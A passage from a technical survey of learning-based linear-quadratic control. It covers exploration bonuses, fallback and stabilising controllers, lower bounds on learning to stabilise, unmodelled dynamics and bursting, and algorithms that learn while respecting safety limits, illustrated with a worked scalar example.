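A fourth approach rewards the agent for visiting states and trying inputs about which it has little data. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this an exploration bonus or intrinsic reward. Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, derived a bonus from an approximation to dual control and tried it in mazes with movable barriers. In March 2026, Bartos and colleagues proposed a version for LQR that is almost as simple to calculate as certainty equivalence.

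Their method changes only the cost. The agent caps each eigenvalue of the matrix gV(t)⁻¹, where g sets the size of the bonus, and subtracts the result from the usual weights Q and R. V(t)⁻¹ is large in directions with little data, so deviations in those directions add less to the cost. The cap keeps the modified cost positive, which prevents the runaway inputs that an unlimited reward for information would cause. The modified cost is still quadratic, with an extra term that multiplies state and input, so a slightly generalised Riccati equation gives the gain. The agent computes a new gain only when the determinant of V(t) has more than doubled and a minimum time has passed.

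In the scalar example, if all the data come from an old gain k, the poorly explored direction is at right angles to (1, −k), and the bonus is proportional to (u + kx)², the squared departure from the old feedback. If the agent has used a gain of 1 and its estimates are now correct, a bonus of 0.3(u + x)² gives a new gain of 0.56, which is a little past the optimum of 0.618 and further from the gain it has already tried.

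But the bonus has no such effect when the old gain is also the best one for the current estimate. Departing from that gain adds a cost proportional to the same square, (u + kx)². If the modified cost stays positive, the bonus is smaller than this added cost, so the gain doesn't change. The agent stuck at 0.21 would stay there, apart from a small effect that fades as data accumulate.

Bartos and colleagues assume a good initial model, which would rule out such a large error, but the same calculation applies to small ones. Their √T guarantee relies on the modified cost never exceeding the true cost of the same controller, and the calculation suggests that it can. The proof sets two upper bounds on the error in the predicted cost, but uses a capped bonus that can be smaller than both, which the bounds don't justify. Adding a little noise would fix this, but it would also introduce the undirected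 exploration that the bonus was meant to avoid.

### The aircraft and drone experiments

Bartos and colleagues compared five methods on two simulated problems, controlling an aircraft's pitch angle and flying a drone. They tuned every method and ran each problem for 200 steps with 40 noise sequences. Two of the methods, OSLO and LagLQ, were optimistic. OSLO solves a semidefinite programme, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, while LagLQ uses an iterative search.

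| Method | Calculation at each update | Required error of the first model | Median regret | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence with added noise | LQR | Independent of T | Comparable | Short |
| Posterior sampling | LQR | Independent of T | Comparable | Short |
| Optimism (OSLO) | Semidefinite programme | Order 1/√T | Comparable | About ten times longer |
| Optimism (LagLQ) | Iterative search | Order 1/log T | Comparable | About ten times longer |
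| Exploration bonus | Generalised LQR | Independent of T | Lowest in both problems | Short |

The methods updated their controllers almost the same number of times, so the difference in total computing time came from how long each update took. This is good evidence that a bonus takes much less computation than full optimism. The evidence on regret is weaker, because the methods performed similarly, the plotted intervals around the medians cover only 60 per cent, and 200 steps are too few to show how regret grows over a long run. The experiments did not compare how far the state strayed in the worst runs.

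### What each scheme risks

Random noise disturbs every direction, including those the agent already knows or doesn't need to know. In the two-channel system from the discussion of controller identifiability, the second input should always be zero, whatever its effect b₂. Optimism, posterior sampling and the bonus all leave it at zero if the agent knows the structure of the system. Adding noise to both inputs keeps disturbing the second one. With b₂ = 1, unit weights and the best noise level from the scalar example, this adds about 72 to the total cost over 10,000 periods and doesn't improve the control. The advantage of noise is that the engineer chooses its size beforehand, so a wrong model can't make the experiments themselves larger.

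The size of the experiment under optimism depends on the model, and the most attractive model may be badly wrong. Suppose the truth is a = b = 1, but the confidence region also contains a = 1 and b = −2. The false model predicts a cost of 1.21 instead of 1.618 because its input is stronger. The agent therefore prefers the false model, even if the data favour the true one somewhat, and uses a gain of −0.41. It expects the state to move from 2 to about 0.34, but on average the state moves to 2.83. With noise of variance 1, a gap that large soon reveals the error, but until then every deviation doubles in two periods.

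A bonus for uncertainty can also encourage an agent to enter states that are unfamiliar because they are dangerous. An aircraft's controller has little data on large pitch angles partly because it has avoided them, and a linear model is least reliable at those angles. The bonus lowers the penalty for going there because the data is scarce. Capping the bonus limits this effect but doesn't identify which unfamiliar states are safe, so some methods for systems with hard limits combine optimism about costs with pessimism about the limits.

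## What can go wrong before the estimates are good

An agent's first estimates are based on very little data, however it explores. If it computes a gain from a bad estimate, the state can grow geometrically until better data improve the estimate or something else stops the growth.

### A bad first estimate

Suppose the agent in the scalar example knows that a = 1 but has to learn b. It starts in state 0, applies an input of 1 and estimates b from the result. The estimate equals 1 plus the noise, so with Gaussian noise of variance 1 it has the wrong sign about 16 per cent of the time. The table shows one such case, in which the first disturbance is −1.2, later disturbances are zero and the agent re-estimates b in every period.

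| Period | State | Estimate of b | Gain | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.90 | 1.90 |
| 2 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.92 | 1.92 |
| 3 | −0.73 | −0.04 | −0.98 | 1.98 |
| 4 | −1.45 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 5 | −0.19 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The state nearly doubles each period, but so do the inputs, and larger inputs give more information about b. After three bad periods, the estimate of b has the right sign. The episode adds only about 5 to the total cost.

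If the agent instead updates its gain only every ten periods, the closed-loop multiplier stays at 1.905 for ten periods and the state goes from −0.2 to −126. The extra cost is about 36,600, more than twice the optimal controller's total cost over 10,000 periods. Many algorithms update in blocks like this because a fixed gain simplifies the proofs.

A gain can also be too large. If the agent believes a = 2 and b = 0.5, it computes a gain of 3.08, and the true closed-loop coefficient is −2.08. The state then changes sign and roughly doubles in size each period.

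### Fallback controllers

Most regret theorems avoid this danger by assuming that the agent starts with a stabilising controller. If the system is stable by itself, a controller that does nothing is enough. Otherwise, as Fisher and Annaswamy point out, someone must already know the dynamics very well to supply one.

Jedra and Proutiere (2021), in *Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control*, use the supplied gain, K₀, as a fallback. Their agent also knows the size of the noise, σ. It starts with K₀, and in each period t it does the following:

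1. Add up the squared sizes of all states so far. If the total is above σ²n t^(1+γ), where n is the number of states, set a switch to K₀. If the total is below σ²n t^(1+γ/2), set the switch to the learned gain. Between these limits, leave the switch as it is.
2. If the schedule calls for an update, re-estimate A and B by least squares and solve the Riccati equation for a new gain. Otherwise keep the old one.
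3. Check that the squared size of the learned gain is at most t^γ and that the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix is at least t^(1/4).
4. If the switch and both checks permit it, apply the learned gain and add noise with variance σ²√n/√t. Otherwise use K₀.

The constant γ can be any positive number, and the schedule can include every period. The gap between the two limits in step 1 keeps the agent from switching back and forth at every small fluctuation. Jedra and Proutiere proved that the expected number of periods in which the agent needs K₀ is finite, so the fallback adds only a constant to the expected regret.

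This fallback limits the total cost but allows very large states. Take γ = 0.5 and σ = 1 in the scalar example, and suppose that after 100 ordinary periods the agent adopts a gain with a closed loop of 1.905 and keeps it. Starting from 1, the state reaches 48 before the total crosses the upper limit. If the agent instead adopts the gain after 10,000 ordinary periods, the state reaches about 1,200, because the limit has grown in the meantime. The check on the gain doesn't prevent this, because in period 100 it accepts any gain up to 3.2, and every gain of 2 or more makes the system unstable.

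The agent is also slow to stop using the fallback. In the earlier of the two cases, it keeps using K₀ for more than 700 periods, even if K₀ is nearly optimal, because the total falls below the lower limit only as that limit rises.

Vignola and colleagues use a stricter test for switching to their fallback, and the switch is permanent. The agent switches if the squared state exceeds a limit proportional to log T even once, or if the estimated model's Riccati equation has no suitable solution. This stops an excursion sooner, but the agent can't recover from a false alarm.

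### Starting without a stabilising controller

An agent without a fallback has to learn to stabilise the system while the state is growing. *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Chen and Hazan, 2020) shows that the total cost can be exponential in the size of the system, whatever algorithm the agent uses.

The proof uses a noiseless system, x(t+1) = A x(t) + u(t), with d states and a matrix A whose entries are random. An agent that knew A could bring the state to zero in one step by choosing u(t) = −A x(t). Otherwise, the agent sees the effect of A on only one state vector per period. As extra information, Chen and Hazan also let it see the effect of A on its own input. After t periods, it therefore knows the effect of A in at most 2t of d independent directions.

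Part of the current state always lies outside those directions. The next multiplication by A sends that part somewhere the agent can't predict, so no input can reliably cancel it. With high probability its squared length at least doubles each period. After d/8 periods, the squared state is at least 2^(d/8 − 1). For 400 states, it exceeds 500 trillion after 50 periods.

A typical deviation in these systems grows about sixfold per period, which makes them far more unstable than most machines. The damage depends on how fast deviations grow and how long the agent takes to learn to stop them. If deviations grow by 5 per cent per period and learning takes 20 periods, the squared state increases only sevenfold. The start can therefore be tolerable on a system whose deviations grow slowly, even though the lower bound for the worst system is exponential.

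Chen and Hazan also give an algorithm that nearly matches the lower bound, even when an adversary chooses the disturbances:

1. Apply a huge input to one actuator, then apply zero input for several periods and record the response. Repeat with each of the other actuators, using an even larger input each time so that the new response swamps whatever remains of the old ones.
2. Compute a stabilising controller from the estimated model, and use it until the state has returned to a normal size.
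3. Continue with an algorithm that requires a stabilising controller.

With the constants in Chen and Hazan's proof, a scalar system with a = b = 1 and disturbances no larger than 1 would receive a first input of about 15 trillion. Their method shows that the problem can be solved at finite cost, but nobody could use the method on a machine. They left open whether an algorithm could match their bound without exponentially large inputs.

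### Systems that take a long time to learn

Even a slowly growing state can be hard to stabilise if the agent's inputs barely affect it. Suppose a = 1 and b is either 0.01 or −0.01. Any gain that stabilises one of these systems destabilises the other. Since the two values of b differ by only 0.02, the agent needs about 10,000 inputs of size 1 to separate the two models' predictions by two standard deviations. A cautious method like that of Dean and colleagues doesn't help, because no controller stabilises every model that the agent still considers possible.

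*Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to a chain of states. The input affects the last state, which affects the one before it, and so on back to the first. Each link passes on a fraction μ of the signal. Only the first state has noise, and without control it is a random walk. Two versions of the system differ only in the sign of the link to the first state, and again no linear feedback rule stabilises both.

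An agent that is to succeed on every such system with probability 1 − δ needs at least

½ (1/μ)^(2κ − 2) ((1 − μ)/μ)² log(1/(3δ))

periods if its inputs have variance 1. The number κ, called the controllability index, is the number of periods before inputs can have reached every part of the state. In the chain it equals the number of states. The table uses μ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05.

| States in the chain | Minimum number of periods |
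|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 243 |
| 10 | 249,000 |
| 20 | 260 billion |

Making the inputs ten times larger cuts the required time by a factor of 100. The main danger here is a long wait rather than an explosion. After 249,000 periods, a random walk with noise of variance 1 has a standard deviation of about 500.

Tsiamis and colleagues also proved that the data required grow at most exponentially with κ if no link is too weak. If κ grows only like the logarithm of the number of states, the number of samples needed to learn to stabilise the system grows polynomially with its size. A large machine with many actuators can therefore be easier to learn than a smaller one whose single actuator works through a long chain.

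Their lower bound relied on most of the states having no noise of their own, which made the system hard to identify. They left open whether noise in every state would remove the difficulty. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) describes systems where it does not. Noise excites every part of the state and makes these systems easy to identify, but the number of samples needed to stabilise them still grows exponentially with the number of states. A model can therefore be accurate by ordinary standards but not accurate enough for choosing a safe gain.

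### Stabilising first

Fisher and Annaswamy avoid the need for an initial stabilising controller by restricting the kind of uncertainty. The engineer must know a stable reference system that the real system could imitate under some feedback rule. Under this condition, which control engineers call matched uncertainty, the unknown part of the dynamics acts through the same channels as the inputs, so the right input could cancel it. The engineer also needs bounds on the unknown parameters, typically including the sign of each actuator's effect. In the scalar example, knowing that sign rules out the wrong-sign error described above.

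Their algorithm has a fast loop for stability and a slow loop for performance. In every period, the fast loop chooses the input that would make the system follow the reference if the current estimates were right. It then corrects the estimates by

prediction error × regressor / (squared length of the regressor),

where the regressor contains the state and input. The denominator has a minimum value so that the correction stays bounded when the regressor is small. If a correction leaves the permitted range, the algorithm moves the estimate to the nearest permitted value.

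Suppose b is known to be 1, a is really 3, and the agent's estimate of a is 0. It aims for a closed-loop coefficient of 0.5, so from a state of 2 it applies an input of 1 and expects to reach 1. Without noise, the state goes to 7. The prediction error is 6, so the estimate of a rises by 6 × 2/4 = 3, to its true value. The next input is −17.5, which takes the state from 7 to 3.5.

Old data don't reduce the size of a correction, as they do in least squares, so the estimates can respond quickly whenever the state starts to grow. But noise keeps moving them. To deal with this, the slow loop runs ordinary recursive least squares alongside and confines the fast estimates to the shrinking least-squares confidence region. When enough new information has arrived, the slow loop solves the Riccati equation and changes the reference to the closed loop that now looks optimal.

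The agent still needs exploration to approach the optimal controller, and with exploration the algorithm achieves the usual √T regret with high probability. But an operator can turn exploration off at any time without losing stability. Optimistic algorithms are also stable in theory without added exploration, but Fisher and Annaswamy note that the state can become very large in practice. One recent version reduces this problem by adding constant-size exploration noise for a limited time at the start.

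Fisher and Annaswamy compared their algorithm with certainty equivalence in 1,000 simulated runs of each problem. One system had three weakly coupled states that grow slowly without control. The two methods did equally well with a stabilising initial gain and plenty of exploration. When the exploration noise was ten times smaller, the new algorithm had lower costs. It also did much better in a test described as starting from a destabilising gain, but the starting model listed for that test implies a gain of about 0.92, which would stabilise the listed system. The published description of the test must therefore contain an error.

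The second problem doesn't have this flaw. A simulated four-rotor drone has lost half the thrust of one rotor and will fall and pitch forward unless the controller adapts. The new algorithm stabilised the drone sooner than certainty equivalence did, kept it more level and had a lower total cost. The published curves show medians and the middle 60 per cent of runs. They support the claim that the method usually recovers faster, but they leave out the worst fifth, where a crash would be most likely.

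### Learning to optimise

In *Learning to Optimize*, Evans and McGough (2018) approached the same problem from economics, asking whether a person who can run simple regressions but can't solve a Riccati equation could learn to make optimal decisions. Their agent knows its own objective and B, the effect of its inputs, but not A. Because it knows B, it can't get stuck with a self-confirming model, but it can still become unstable.

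The agent works with shadow prices. The shadow price of a state variable is the value, over the whole future, of having one more unit of it. The agent believes that these prices depend linearly on the state, and in each period it goes through four steps:

1. Re-estimate A from past states and inputs, and re-estimate the price rule from past states and prices.
2. Forecast how tomorrow's shadow prices will depend on today's input.
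3. Choose the input that best balances today's payoff against the forecast value of tomorrow's state, as if there were only two periods.
4. Work out what one more unit of each state variable would have been worth today, and record this as a new price observation.

In the scalar example without discounting, a price rule amounts to a guess for P. An agent that guesses P chooses a gain of P/(1 + P), and its calculation in step 4 then implies a new value of 1 + P/(1 + P). If the agent starts with a guess of 0 and adopts the new value each time, its guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615, approaching the correct value of 1.618. The real agent's guess changes more gradually because the agent averages over its past price observations.

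Evans and McGough proved that the estimates of A and of the price rule converge to the right values with probability one, and so does the agent's behaviour. The theorem is local, so the agent has to start close enough to the right values. The theorem also requires a "projection facility", a rule that pulls the estimates back whenever they stray too far from those values. In general, this rule is necessary because an unusual run of shocks can push the estimates into a region where the agent's own decisions make the state explode. The designer therefore has to know roughly where the right values lie, which an agent does not know at the beginning.

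Evans and McGough's simulations without the projection facility show how much the underlying system matters. They designed one two-dimensional example to be almost explosive. Even under optimal control, the largest eigenvalue of the closed loop was 0.9966, so a disturbance takes about 200 periods to fade by half. Errors in the price rule also faded by less than 1 per cent per iteration. Every run started at the optimum, yet 80 per cent left a fixed neighbourhood of it within 300 periods. Evans and McGough call these paths divergent, though the state did not necessarily grow without limit.

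In a milder example, the largest eigenvalue was 0.8429, and disturbances halved in about four periods. All 500 runs, each 2,500 periods long with a random starting point, moved towards the optimum and stayed near it. In both examples the agent gave more weight to recent data, so its estimates never settled completely. This made the tests harsher than the theorem's setting, where new data matter less and less.

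The agent's starting beliefs can also matter. In an example with one state variable, where more of the state is harmful, the price rule has a single coefficient. Its correct value is about −3.2, and there is an unstable resting point at about 1.3. Repeated simulations converged without projection when the agent started with a negative coefficient, which meant it correctly believed that more of the state was harmful. From a starting value above 1.3, even exact iteration does not lead to the correct value. Knowing the sign of an effect can be more useful at the start than knowing its size, as it was for b in the first example of this section.

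### Rohrs's counterexample

All these dangers arise even when the agent's model class includes the true system. In practice, engineers leave fast effects, such as actuator delay or wing flexing, out of their models. By around 1980, control theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, but the proofs assumed that the models left out no such effects.

In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) tested a wide class of these controllers by analysis and simulation and concluded that the assumptions were too restrictive for real systems. A longer report, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983), traced the problem to two "infinite-gain operators" in the error equations. The ratio of such an operator's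 output to its input has no upper limit, so a small disturbance can have an arbitrarily large effect. A sinusoidal command at certain frequencies, or a persistent disturbance in the measured output, could raise the controller's gain until it excited the fast dynamics and the whole system became unstable.

A one-period delay in the scalar example shows how this kind of error arises. Suppose the system is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t−1) + w(t), but the agent assumes each input acts at once. It knows that a = 1 and estimates b by comparing each change in the state with the current input. If the input is a sine wave, the estimate tends to the cosine of the angle by which the wave advances in one period. This is close to the correct value of 1 for a slow wave, but it is −0.5 for a wave that repeats every three periods. The agent then uses a gain of −0.78, and the state grows by about 50 per cent per period.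 More data of the same kind would only make the agent more confident in the wrong sign.

A model that is accurate for slow inputs can be misleading when the controller becomes more aggressive. An agent that estimates b = 1 expects any gain between 0 and 2 to be stable, but the delay lowers the limit to 1. At a gain of 1.2, the agent expects deviations to shrink by four fifths each period, but they oscillate and grow by almost 10 per cent. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, concludes that, in general, a fitted model is valid only for a limited range of controllers. A change of gain that looks like an improvement can therefore make the system unstable, so an engineer may want to limit how far the gain can move at one time.

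### Bursting

Adaptive controllers can also fail after running well for a long time. The state suddenly becomes large for a short while and then settles again, which control engineers call bursting. It can happen when a controller keeps adjusting its estimates even though its data are no longer varied enough to determine them.

In the scalar example, the estimates can drift unnoticed because the self-confirming models form a continuous path from the true model, with b = 1, to one with b = 0.01 and a = 0.93. If disturbances slowly move the estimates along this path, each model still predicts the data well, while the gain falls from 0.618 to 0.07. A further small change, to b = −0.01, makes the gain negative. The state then grows by 7 per cent per period, doubling about every ten periods. This growth provides the missing information, so the estimates recover and the system settles down again.

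Ordinary least squares resists such drift because it keeps counting old data. Many practical controllers gradually discount old data to follow a changing system, which makes them more vulnerable to drift. After 10,000 periods with shrinking exploration noise, the agent in the scalar example had an information level of 145 in its weakest direction. If it then stops exploring and discounts its data by 1 per cent per period, that level falls to 1 after about 500 periods. A single unusual observation can then outweigh everything the agent had learned in that direction.

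### Remedies

One remedy for bursting is to keep the data informative, which is partly why Fisher and Annaswamy recommend continued exploration. They explore with a sum of sine waves instead of random noise, because noise contains all frequencies and so excites the fast dynamics that the model omits. With sine waves, the engineer can choose frequencies at which the model is reliable. In their simulations, which had no unmodelled dynamics, learning was slightly slower and regret slightly higher with sine waves than with noise.

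A controller can also stop adjusting its estimates when the prediction error is no larger than the expected noise. This dead zone prevents small disturbances from moving the estimates, but it makes the controller miss small real changes.

Other methods restrict the estimates to a region the engineer considers plausible. In the scalar example, requiring b to be at least 0.2 would stop the drift long before the gain changed sign. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues showed in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that a smooth version of this restriction can also protect against unmodelled dynamics. When an estimate reaches the boundary of the region, the controller behaves like an ordinary linear one, and engineers know how to analyse the stability of linear controllers. Their guarantee removes earlier restrictions on the system's initial state, but it applies only to fixed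 linear systems whose states the controller can measure. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, obtains stability margins for a similar class of systems with a modified update rule. It describes obtaining practically useful margins of this kind as a problem open since the early 1980s.

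## Learning without ever crossing a safety limit

The methods described so far bring a growing state back under control, but they don't keep it within a fixed limit. A limit that applies from the first period also restricts the agent's experiments, because the agent has to know that an input is safe before trying it. Several algorithms now satisfy such limits with regret of order T^(2/3) or √T, but they depend on experiments that stay safe and informative however often the agent repeats them. If no such experiment exists, regret can grow in proportion to T.

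### Kinds of limit

The strictest safety limit is a hard limit, which every state must satisfy whatever the disturbances are. Suppose the noise in the scalar example is uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, which still gives it a variance of 1. Under a fixed gain k, the noise can push the state as far as 1.73/(1 − |1 − k|) from zero. This is 2.80 for the optimal gain of 0.618, so a limit of ±3 makes no difference, but a limit of ±2 requires a gain between 0.866 and 1.134. Even for an agent that knows the dynamics, the lowest cost in that range is 1.78 per period, 10 per cent more than the optimum without a limit.

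If the noise is Gaussian, no controller can guarantee staying within a hard limit, however wide, though a wider limit makes crossings rarer. Even an agent that knows a and b and cancels the whole deviation in every period will exceed ±3 about once in 370 periods. Its chance of getting through 10,000 periods without a crossing is about two in a trillion.

For this reason, Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, limit the expected next state, ax + bu, which an agent that knows the dynamics can control exactly. With bounded noise, this is equivalent to a hard limit on the state itself. For example, keeping the state within ±2 means keeping the expected next state within ±0.27. With Gaussian noise, the state stays within its limit only with high probability. Keeping the expected next state within ±1.44 is enough to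 keep the state within ±6 for 10,000 periods with a probability of 95 per cent.

*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* uses a third kind of limit, which must hold in each period with a stated probability. If that probability is 99 per cent, the agent may still cross the limit in 100 of 10,000 periods on average. A 99 per cent guarantee for the whole run is much stricter, since it allows only a 1 per cent chance of any crossing.

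### Why a limit makes errors expensive

When a safety limit changes the optimal controller, the best gain moves from the flat bottom of the cost curve to a sloped part. Raising the gain by 0.01 from 0.866, the best value under the limit, adds 0.013 to the cost per period. That is about 40 times as much as the same increase adds at 0.618, the best value without the limit.

An agent that is unsure of the dynamics has to keep a safety margin. Suppose it knows that a is 1 and that b is within 5 per cent of 1. To stay within the limit of ±2 for every possible b, it needs a gain of at least 0.912, which raises the cost from 1.78 to 1.85. If b could be off by more than 13 per cent, no fixed gain is provably safe, so the agent can't start.

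Experiments also need some of the margin before the safety limit. With b = 1 and a gain of 1, the agent can add input noise of up to 0.27 with no risk of the state passing the limit of 2. If the limit were 3, it could add up to 1.27.

*Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu and colleagues, 2018) gave a general method for exploring within safety limits. The agent adds bounded noise to a feedback rule and treats that noise as one more disturbance. It then uses convex optimisation to search for a rule that keeps the system within the limits for every model within the margin of error and every possible disturbance. If it finds one, the solution also proves that the rule is safe.

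They tested the method on a simulated system with two states, each limited to ±8, an input limited to ±4, and disturbances no larger than 0.1. Starting from a rough model, the agent could safely add noise of up to 0.5, but the largest safe noise shrank as the limits tightened. Their performance guarantee also requires a safety margin that depends on the model's error. No controller could provide that margin at errors of 0.05 or more, while at 0.03 or less the margin barely worsened performance. In this example, at least, better data helped mainly by making a safe controller possible.

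Dean and colleagues bounded the excess cost of the controller the agent has after T periods of learning. The bound is about 1/√T plus the cost of the safety margin. Later papers credit this method with regret of order T^(2/3), a slightly different result that follows if the cost of the margin also shrinks in proportion to the error. An agent that explores for N periods incurs a cost proportional to N and is left with an error of about 1/√N. That error adds a cost of about T/√N over the rest of the run, and the two costs balance when N is T^(2/3).

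### Changing controllers safely

Switching between two safe controllers can be unsafe, which is another problem for an agent that improves its controller during the run. A drone can safely fly fast near a wall if its controller brakes hard. A controller that brakes more gently may also be safe, because it never reaches such speeds. But if the gentler controller takes over while the drone is flying fast, the drone may hit the wall.

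Li, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, solve this by changing controllers gradually. Their agent works in blocks that double in length. In each block it does the following:

1. Compute a controller that is safe for every model in the confidence region and leaves room for exploration noise. Move to it in small steps.
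2. Explore for about N^(2/3) of the block's N periods, with bounded noise whose size doesn't shrink.
3. Re-estimate the dynamics and compute a new safe controller that leaves no room for noise. Again, move to it in small steps.
4. Use this controller without exploring until the block ends.

If the agent moves straight from the old controller to the new one, the path may take it through controllers that aren't certified safe under either confidence region. The agent therefore moves first to an intermediate controller that is safe under both regions, and then to the new one. The algorithm sets each input to a weighted sum of recent disturbances, which the agent infers from its prediction errors. The limits on the state then become linear constraints on the weights, which makes these calculations fast.

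The algorithm explores in bursts because small amounts of noise cause more loss near a safety limit. Without a limit, noise of size s adds a loss of about s² per period. Near a limit, the agent has to keep a margin for the noise, which adds a loss of about s per period. If it explored all the time, over T periods it would lose about Ts to the margin and √T/s to its remaining errors, and the best choice of s would make the total of order T^(3/4). Exploring in bursts reduces this to order T^(2/3), because the agent needs the extra margin only part of the time. Over 10,000 periods, T^(3/4) is 1,000, T^(2/3) is about 464 and √T is 100.

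Li and colleagues proved that the inputs always stay within their limits, and that the states stay within theirs for the whole run with a probability the designer chooses. Their regret bound is relative to the best safe linear controller.

### When the limit does the exploring

A limit can also help the agent learn. Schiffer and Janson noticed that a controller obeying a limit is usually nonlinear, and that this variation provides information that a fixed gain does not.

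A controller could apply −0.618x unless that would put the expected next state outside the range ±0.5, in which case it would apply just enough input to put the expected next state on the edge. The limit takes effect when the state is beyond ±1.31, which happens in about one period in five if the noise is Gaussian. From a state of 1, the input is −0.618 as usual, but from a state of 2, it is −1.5 instead of −1.24. Because the ratio of input to state varies, the data can separate a from b without any deliberate experiment.

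The information in the weakest direction grows by about 0.004 per period. After 10,000 periods it is around 40, less than the 145 that shrinking input noise provided in the example without limits. But it grows in proportion to T, so after a million periods it is over 4,000, compared with 1,450 from the shrinking noise.

Schiffer and Janson call this effect "free exploration". In 2024 they proved, for systems with one state and one input, regret of order √T if the noise is spread widely enough to make the limit matter often, and T^(2/3) for any noise with thin tails. In 2025 they removed the gap between these two rates for controllers of the kind just described.

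Their algorithm starts with about √T periods of exploration under a controller known to be safe. It then uses the estimated dynamics to decide which of two cases applies:

- If the limit often affects the controller, the agent learns quickly, with an error of about 1/√t after t periods. An error of that size costs about 1/√t per period near a limit, so the total is of order √T.
- If the limit rarely affects the controller, the agent uses the best controller for the problem without limits and corrects it when necessary. The corrections happen in at most a fraction of order T^(−1/4) of the periods, and each costs about T^(−1/4). Their total is again of order √T.

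When T is 10,000, T^(−1/4) is 0.1. Leaving constants aside, the second case then has 1,000 corrections that cost 0.1 each, or 100 altogether.

Schiffer and Janson also compare their agent with a stronger controller than the one in Li and colleagues' theorem. Their comparison is the best controller that is linear except where the limit takes effect. A fixed gain would be a weak standard, because under Gaussian noise the only one that keeps the expected next state within finite limits is the gain that cancels the whole deviation. In the scalar example, that gain has a cost of 2.00 per period.

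### An optimistic plan, scaled back

In April 2026, *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* achieved √T regret for systems with any number of states and inputs, assuming Gaussian noise and probabilistic safety limits.

The algorithm describes a controller by the variances and covariances of the states and inputs it produces. In the scalar example, these are the variance of the state, the variance of the input and the covariance between them. The average cost is the sum of the two variances. Keeping the state below 2.44 with 99 per cent probability requires its variance to be at most 1.10. The optimal controller without this limit produces a state variance of 1.17, so it would violate the limit.

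After an initial period of exploration, the agent repeats these steps whenever the determinant of its information matrix has doubled:

1. Estimate the dynamics by least squares, leaving out the most recent observations.
2. Make an optimistic plan. Among all variances and covariances that meet the limit under some model consistent with the data, choose those with the lowest cost.
3. Estimate the variances and covariances that a controller known to be safe would produce.
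4. Mix the two, using as much of the optimistic plan as possible while the result still meets the limit with an allowance for the model's error.
5. Move towards this mixture in small steps, computing the gain and the amount of input noise that should produce it.

The optimistic plan alone could be unsafe because its model may be too favourable. Suppose the known safe controller has a gain of 1, which gives the state a variance of 1 and costs 2.00 per period. Suppose also that the optimistic plan happens to be right, with a gain of about 0.70, a variance of 1.10 and a cost of 1.64 per period. Early on, the agent might have to add 0.05 to the plan's variance and 0.01 to the safe controller's to allow for errors. The largest safe mixture then contains 64 per cent of the plan, because 0.64 × 1.15 + 0.36 × 1.01 is 1.10, the safety limit.

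| Allowance for the plan | Allowance for the safe controller | Share of the plan | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too large to use the plan | – | 0% | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 64% | 1.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 91% | 1.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.64 |

The 64 per cent mixture corresponds to a gain of 0.80 plus input noise with a variance of 0.02. Mixing therefore adds a little exploration in this case, and the noise shrinks as the agent becomes more confident in the plan.

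The method uses small steps and delayed data because the limit applies in every period. After a sudden change of controller, the actual variance might differ from the planned variance for a while. Leaving out the latest observations keeps the current controller from depending on the latest noise, so the proof can treat the next state as Gaussian.

The paper proves that, for runs above a minimum length, the limit holds in every period and regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, with high probability. The minimum length and the constant in the proof can become large if the known controller only narrowly satisfies the limit. The paper leaves open whether certainty equivalence could reach the same rate under limits.

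| Work | Limit | Noise | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | Every state and input | Bounded | Many dimensions | Final excess cost of about 1/√T, plus the cost of the margin |
| Li and colleagues | Every state and input | Bounded | Many dimensions | Regret of T^(2/3) |
| Schiffer and Janson, first paper | Expected next state | Thin-tailed | One dimension | T^(2/3), or √T if the noise is spread widely |
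| Schiffer and Janson, second paper | Expected next state | Thin-tailed | One dimension | √T |
| *Rate-Optimal Regret* | Each period, with a stated probability | Gaussian | Many dimensions | √T |

These rates suggest that a safety limit need not add much regret in the long run, since √T is also the best rate without one when A and B are both unknown. But the results assume that the agent already has a controller that satisfies the limit with margin to spare, or a small enough range of possible models to compute one. This is a strong assumption, since the fallback controllers discussed earlier only had to be stabilising.

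The agent must also keep collecting informative data while it uses this safe controller. In these systems it does, because noise keeps moving the state and the margin leaves room for small experiments. The system is stable, so the effect of each experiment fades, and a safe experiment remains equally safe to repeat later.

### When experiments use up the margin

Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, studies systems in which safety margin can't be recovered once it is used. The analysis depends on what Saligrama calls commitment, which is when an agent takes the first action that would leave no safe way to continue under some model it was supposed to guard against. The agent needs evidence against that model before it acts, because the result of the action comes too late to keep it safe.

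Precommitment information is the most evidence that any safe policy can collect before this point. Saligrama measures it in nats, as the average natural logarithm of how many times more probable the observations are under the true model than under the alternative. One nat of evidence typically multiplies the odds in favor of the true model by about 2.7.

The main example is a machine that may be healthy or worn. In each round the agent chooses a power level u between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of u. Running the machine uses up θu² of its thermal headroom, which starts at 2 and never recovers. A healthy machine has θ = 0 and can run at full power forever. A worn one has θ = 1 and overheats once the squares of the power levels add up to more than 2. The agent sees only θu plus noise with variance 1, not the headroom itself.

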